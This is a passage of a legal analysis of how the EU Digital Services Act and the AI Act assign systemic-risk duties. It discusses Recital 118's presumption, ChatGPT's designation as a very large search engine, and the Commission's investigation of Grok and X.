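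The risk plausibly depends on advanced capabilities, because a provider's large lead makes customers and governments dependent on it. Palumbo draws on research into public utilities to explain that control over infrastructure also brings political power. A provider whose model drafts regulations for twenty governments could influence all of them even if its prices were fair.

The DSA can cover power over public debate. If a social network could quietly reduce one political party's audience, it would have to assess that ability as a risk to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. Article 34 lists no similar risk for economic power.

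Companies have a conflict of interest in assessing this risk, because an honest report would list the customers who can't switch providers, which is evidence a competition authority would want. The AI Office is better placed to compare providers across the whole market, though it would need figures from each of them.

### Mass job loss as a test

Palumbo mentions unemployment as a risk that the AI Act's open-ended definition might include. Recital 110 doesn't mention employment, but large-scale job loss would meet most of the definition more easily than discrimination does. Job loss would be specific to high-impact capabilities if only the best models could replace the workers, it would affect the EU market, and it would spread through every company that builds on the model.

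Job losses caused by AI may not count as "negative effects". A model that replaces translators does what its buyers want, and the buyers' customers may pay less. The AI Act also aims to promote the use of AI. The Charter protects the right to engage in work and forbids unjustified dismissal, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone's occupation will survive.

On the other hand, the definition does not require a malfunction or wrongdoing. Article 9 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to take account of a high level of employment in all its policies. The labour market and unemployment insurance are also social systems, so job loss would satisfy both of Palumbo's conditions.

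One way to draw the line is by speed. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million of the EU's roughly 200 million jobs. Over 20 years, that is 500,000 jobs a year, and employers could manage much of the loss by not replacing people who retire. Over two years, it is 5 million a year. If each unemployed person costs the state €20,000 a year in benefits and lost taxes (an invented figure), the total would reach €200 billion a year once all 10 million were out of work, and the insurance system may fail people who never competed with AI.

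Under the collective reading, the definition covers the sudden decline, because it threatens an institution everyone depends on, but not the slow one, which is an economic change. The widest reading covers both, and the narrowest covers either only if it damages health, security or rights.

Even a sudden rise in unemployment fits badly with the Code's procedure, which bars a provider from proceeding if it judges a risk unacceptable. The provider would in effect decide how much unemployment Europe should tolerate, which is a question for parliaments. But it may know earlier than any ministry which tasks its next model can do, so it could be reasonable to require the provider to share that forecast with the AI Office.

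The DSA covers economic harm less well. If a very large marketplace puts local shops out of business, one could describe this as an effect on their employees' right to work, but that reading would make nearly every successful business a systemic risk. Article 34 contains nothing else closely related to employment.

### A short list or slow harms

Those who want a short list argue mainly that a longer one would be hard to enforce. A regulator with limited staff can check whether a provider tested if its model could help with weapons, but it would struggle to prove that the provider had misjudged the model's effect on inequality. Griffin, who wants environmental risks included, concedes that the Commission has an incentive to choose cases it can win against rich companies.

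The objection that companies get to define vague interests also applies to adding more interests to the list. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, finds the values the DSA already names vague and contestable. Griffin's case for including the environment is consistent with this, because Griffin sees every decision about what counts as a risk as a political choice, including the decision to leave the environment out.

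Supporters of a longer list reply that the harms called "enforceable" are often just the familiar ones. In a letter published by CDT, civil society groups objected that the Code's third draft departed from an international scientific report. That report treats several harms from general-purpose AI as well established, including scams and non-consensual intimate images. Those examples justify a longer list, but they aren't slow or diffuse harms.

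Uuk and colleagues address slow harms more directly, concluding that systemic risks are usually cumulative and rarely have a single source, much like climate change. If so, a list confined to sudden disasters would miss most systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues partly accept this in the Code's preamble, where signatories recognise that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. A provider could make such projections for electricity use or job automation just as it does for cyberattacks.

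The two sides are closer on whether companies should have to measure a harm than on whether they should have to withhold a product. At a minimum, Griffin wants platforms to publish the direct and estimated indirect environmental impacts of their services every year, and the Commission could recommend this in guidance without fining anyone. AI providers already have to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption under Annex XI of the AI Act. The AI Office could ask for comparable figures on water use, automated tasks and dependent public services, and add them up across providers. But even if the total were alarming, Article 55 would only let the Office act against individual providers, each of which could point out that its own share was small.

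## When one product falls under both laws

A company that runs a very large social network may build a chatbot into it, using its own general-purpose AI model. As the platform's operator, the company must assess systemic risks under Article 34 of the DSA. If the model has high-impact capabilities, the company must also assess systemic risks as the model's provider, under Article 55 of the AI Act. The legislators foresaw this overlap and used the AI Act's preamble, mainly Recital 118, to try to limit duplicated work. How well the laws fit together now matters for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026, and for Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X.

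### The presumption in Recital 118

Under *Recital 118* of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), AI models and systems embedded in a designated platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should" therefore "be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

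If a network has properly assessed how its chatbot could mislead voters and has reduced that risk, the AI Office would presume that the company has also met its AI Act duty for that risk. The AI Office could still prove otherwise, because a presumption mainly determines who has to produce the evidence.

Read literally, the presumption covers any company that is subject to the DSA's duties, even one that ignores them. *EU AI Act unpacked #13*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, and *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) both add the condition that the company must comply with those duties. They are surely right, since otherwise a platform that had never assessed its chatbot could claim to have done so under the AI Act.

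The exception is harder to apply. If the network's chatbot could guide a user through an attack on a waterworks, the company could argue that the DSA covers this risk, because Article 34 names public security, and that the presumption therefore holds. But the DSA concerns risks from a service, and the model would keep this ability if the network removed the chatbot and sold the model to other companies. Karathanasis (2025), in *AI Act and DSA*, counts help with harmful capabilities among the risks that the DSA doesn't fully address, along with "intrinsic misalignment", a flaw in the model rather than in how a platform uses it. This reading is better because a platform could thoroughly study what people see and do on its service without testing the model on industrial control systems.

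The words "emerge and are identified" also don't specify who has to look for such risks. If a company could rely on the presumption until somebody found a risk that the DSA doesn't cover, it would have a good reason not to test for any. The recital makes more sense if the provider still identifies all its model's risks under the AI Act, and then relies on its DSA work for the ones that Article 34 covers.

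### Which models and duties the presumption reaches

Neither law defines "embedded". A chatbot that opens inside a social network's app clearly counts. A model that sorts reported posts should count too, even though users never see it, because Article 34 covers a service's algorithmic systems. If a social network only links to a separate chatbot website, the chatbot probably isn't embedded, even if the same company owns both.

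Many models are only partly embedded in a platform. Suppose a model answers 300 million requests a day in the EU, 90 million through its developer's own social network and 210 million through other companies' products (invented figures). Recital 118 applies only "to the extent that" a model is embedded, so the DSA assessment covers 30% of that use and the provider still needs an AI Act assessment for the other 70%. Since the provider has to test the same model either way, the presumption may spare it very little work.

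The presumption fits even less well if the network licenses the model from another company. The network then assesses risks under the DSA, while the developer owes the duties under Article 55 and may never see the confidential parts of the network's assessment. The recital doesn't limit the presumption to companies in the same group, but it would be odd if a developer could meet its own duties through a customer's report that it hasn't read in full.

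The meaning of "corresponding" is a little clearer. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55 of the AI Act corresponds to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The duty to evaluate models has a loose counterpart in Article 35, which lists testing algorithmic systems as a possible mitigation measure. The DSA has no equivalent of the duties to report serious incidents involving a model and to protect the model against theft, so those continue to apply in full.

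Freshfields also points out that platforms assess risks once a year or before a critical change, whereas the AI Act requires continuous assessment. If an update in March gives a model a dangerous new skill, an assessment from the previous August can hardly show that the provider has dealt with it.

### What a recital can and cannot do

The presumption appears only in the preamble. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Article 55 contains no exception for embedded models. The legislators could have put this presumption in an article too, as they did in Article 55(2), which gives a presumption of conformity to providers that follow European harmonised standards.

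A company can therefore cite Recital 118 when arguing about how much extra work Article 55 requires, but it can't use the recital to refuse that work. It might also cite the recital to argue for a lower fine if it relied on the presumption in good faith.

Companies have complained about this uncertainty. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* describes an October 2025 study for the European Parliament, which found that the two laws' assessments follow different methods and that it is unclear how far one can satisfy the other. The study recommended joint guidance from the supervisors in the short term and legislative changes later. In November 2025, the Commission reported that the AI Act was among the laws that most often cause overlaps or ambiguity in applying the DSA.

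Karathanasis warns that the ambiguity leads to "over-assessment", where companies carry out exhaustive, costly reviews to protect themselves, and is especially concerned about small companies. That concern is weaker for the systemic-risk duties, because few small companies have 45 million users or train a frontier model.

The presumption is more useful to some companies than to others. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so it has promised to assess the four named risks whatever Recital 118 means. Meta refused to sign, so it can't rely on the Code, and it already has to assess Facebook and Instagram under the DSA. If Meta has a model in the stricter tier, the presumption is therefore more useful to it than to OpenAI.

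### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox under the Digital Services Act. They have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI had reported about 120 million in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

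The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports applying this definition to chatbots. According to the recital, AI systems can be intermediary services, the broad class of services that the DSA regulates. Its example is a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer, which fairly describes ChatGPT with search switched on.

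The media law scholar Tobias Mast considers the designation defensible for much the same reason. He notes in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the definition doesn't require a list of links and that many people use chatbots as search engines. He expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be designated once they pass the threshold.

*Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, details a conceptual objection to applying the DSA's categories to chatbots. Those categories assume that a service transmits or stores information from its users, and the law limits the service's liability for that information. A chatbot's user supplies only a prompt and the model writes the answer, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI should have the same protection from liability as a company that hosts other people's posts.

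The objection has less force against the duty to assess risks. A search engine that writes one answer probably influences what the reader believes more than one that shows ten links, so it would be strange to exempt it because it writes the answer. Bassini and Palumbo themselves favour extending the DSA's approach to generative AI, with providers accepting the risk duties in exchange for the liability protection. So far, only the duties clearly apply to OpenAI.

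Those duties cover more of ChatGPT than the word "search" suggests. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because this affects how visible news publishers are. OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation, so it must also assess its advertising system and publish an archive of the advertisements. Researchers can apply for internal data under Article 40, as AlgorithmWatch has done with Google.

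### Whether the chat function is a "related system"

In its press release, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" with interactive and search functions. It had not published its decision when Mast commented two days after the designation. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and OpenAI's duties for that part of the service may depend on Article 34, which covers a designated service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The DSA doesn't define a related system.

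If someone asks ChatGPT for the date of the next election and the model looks it up online, the duties clearly cover the answer. If the model instead answers from memory and gets the date wrong, the duties should still apply, because failing to run a needed search is a fault in how the search service functions. It is much harder to say whether they apply when a user talks about despair for three hours and the model never searches. OpenAI's duty then depends on whether the chat function counts as a related system.

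Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, because the same model writes both chat and search answers in the same window, and a user may not notice which kind they are getting. They add that even if the chat function is not a related system, Article 34 still allows the Commission to examine how OpenAI designs and trains the model, since this also shapes the search answers.

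Excluding it would also leave a gap. Bassini and Palumbo use the example of conversations about self-harm. A provider can train a model to handle these better, and the AI Act's duties for models can cover that. But a good service may also need to warn the user, interrupt the session or contact emergency services. These safeguards belong to the application around the model, which Article 55 doesn't regulate.

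But a designation is supposed to specify which service the duties cover. The Commission relied on OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million people, which counted those who used search. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. They see the ChatGPT decision as consistent with this, but OpenAI could use the same precedent to argue that its duties cover only search.

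Calvet-Bademunt and Barata made a related argument in 2024. Private messaging falls outside the DSA's rules for hosting services, so in their view a chatbot that talks to individual users on a platform would in principle be excluded too. The argument is stronger for platforms than for search engines. A service must spread information to the public to count as a platform, but search engines have always answered one person at a time, so the privacy of a conversation is a weak reason to exclude them.

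The most serious problem with a broad reading of "related system" is that it has no clear limit. If every product that shares a model with ChatGPT search were a related system, OpenAI would have to assess its coding tools as part of a search engine. A workable limit would be to include only what a person can reach in the same conversation as a search. That would cover the three-hour conversation about despair but not a separate coding tool. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission will adopt such a limit, but OpenAI's first risk assessment should at least show what limit the company applies.

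### What the Commission can reach in the Grok case

Since 2024, X has deployed Grok for several purposes, including generating text and images for users and adding context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this estimate from a sample.

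On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of using Grok on its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X carried out a separate risk assessment before deploying features with a critical impact on its risks, and whether X sent that assessment to the Commission. On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation into X's recommender systems that had been open since December 2023.

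The evidence that X failed to assess the risk looks strong. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a "low risk item". The reports also treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. That approach can't protect a child whose photo someone else uploads, because the child may have no account.

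Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. X could argue that Grok is a separate product, but Vergnolle's conclusion seems hard to dispute for the version inside X. The Commission could use its decision to define "related system", and that definition would also affect ChatGPT.

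If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X and order the company to comply, for instance by changing what Grok can do with photos on the platform. X must also deal with the spread of illegal images wherever they were made. On 3 December 2026, the Commission applied the same logic to advertisements when it criticised Meta for not sufficiently assessing scam advertisements in which AI-generated versions of public figures recommend investments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That criticism applies whichever company's model produced the fakes.

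The DSA gives the Commission much less power over the model behind Grok. The Commission can ask how the model contributes to risks on X, but the DSA has no general rules on which images a developer may use for training or which safeguards it must include when it supplies the model to other businesses. Bassini and Palumbo call this a structural gap, in which the Commission may be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok. The stand-alone Grok app is a borderline case. X's duties cover it only if it is a related system, and someone could use the app to make an image and send it privately without opening X.

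Labelling AI-generated content would not close this gap. Under the AI Act, developers must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave developers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Recital 136 links these marks to the DSA, because platforms can use them to find manipulated content and reduce the risks it creates, for example to elections. The companion recital reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 120* makes nearly the same point. But Recital 136 adds that a label must not influence the decision on whether content is illegal, so a sexualised image of a child remains illegal even if it is marked.

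The Grok investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Other cases give only a rough idea of how long it might take. The Commission reached preliminary findings against Temu about nine months after opening proceedings, but took more than two and a half years in the Meta case about scam advertisements.

### Who supervises AI inside very large services

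The 2026 amendments to the AI Act close part of the gap that Bassini and Palumbo described in April 2026. The amendments ban AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing sexualised images of real people, and the ban applies to Grok itself, including the stand-alone app. But the ban took effect only on 2 December 2026, so the Commission has to rely on the DSA for the images from early 2026.

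The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban in Grok's case. The revised Article 75 makes it the only AI Act supervisor of AI inside designated services, even if another company supplies the underlying model. Article 99 allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaching the ban, compared with a maximum of 6% under the DSA.

This exclusive power covers the companies that provide such systems, but not most of their customers. If a very large professional network offers employers an AI tool that ranks applicants, the AI Office supervises the network, while national authorities supervise the employers that use the tool. A national authority that suspects the network of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

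The preamble to the amendments also describes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing AI inside a designated service. The Commission's DSA staff can ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the Office can still enforce the AI Act afterwards. This approach is more cautious than Recital 118 because it settles which assessment comes first without presuming compliance. However, it concerns AI systems, so it doesn't replace the recital's presumption for models.

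Both teams belong to the Commission, but under the same recital they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the DSA investigators had X's internal tests of Grok, the AI Office couldn't use them to enforce the ban without X's consent. It could demand the same tests under its own powers, but that would take longer. The rule protects companies from having documents they had to hand over for one purpose used to accuse them of something else. It also weakens one of the main advantages of having a single institution supervise both laws.

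If both investigations led to fines for the same conduct, the authorities would have to take the earlier final penalty into account to keep the total proportionate.

### Six harms under both laws

In the table, "covered" means a company's duties under the law extend to the harm, and "arguable" means the answer depends on a disputed reading. The DSA column assumes that the harm occurs on a designated service if it can occur on one. The AI Act column refers to the systemic-risk duties for models unless it mentions another rule, and assumes that any general-purpose model involved is in the stricter tier.

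The three "arguable" entries all depend on how strictly the AI Office reads the same words in Article 3(65). A looser reading could move all three towards "covered". The hiring example concerns software that an employer buys separately. If the tool belonged to a very large professional network, Article 34(1)(b) of the DSA would cover it.

| Harm | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong voting dates from a chatbot | Covered: Article 34(1)(c), "electoral processes" | Arguable: Article 3(65), "specific to the high-impact capabilities" |
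| Addictive feeds | Covered: Article 34(1)(d), serious consequences for well-being | Not covered: Article 3(63), since a feed's recommender system is normally not a general-purpose model |
| A little-used model that aids attackers | Not covered: Article 33, fewer than 45 million users | Covered: Article 3(65), "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public security |
| Sexualised images of real people | Covered: Article 34(1)(a), illegal content | Covered since 2 December 2026: the ban in Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) |
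| Lost news traffic | Covered: Article 34(1)(b), media pluralism, if harm to it is foreseeable | Arguable: Article 3(65), "specific to the high-impact capabilities" |
| Biased hiring | Not covered: Article 33, since the employer's software is not a designated service | Arguable: Article 3(65), as above; separate high-risk rules in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027 |
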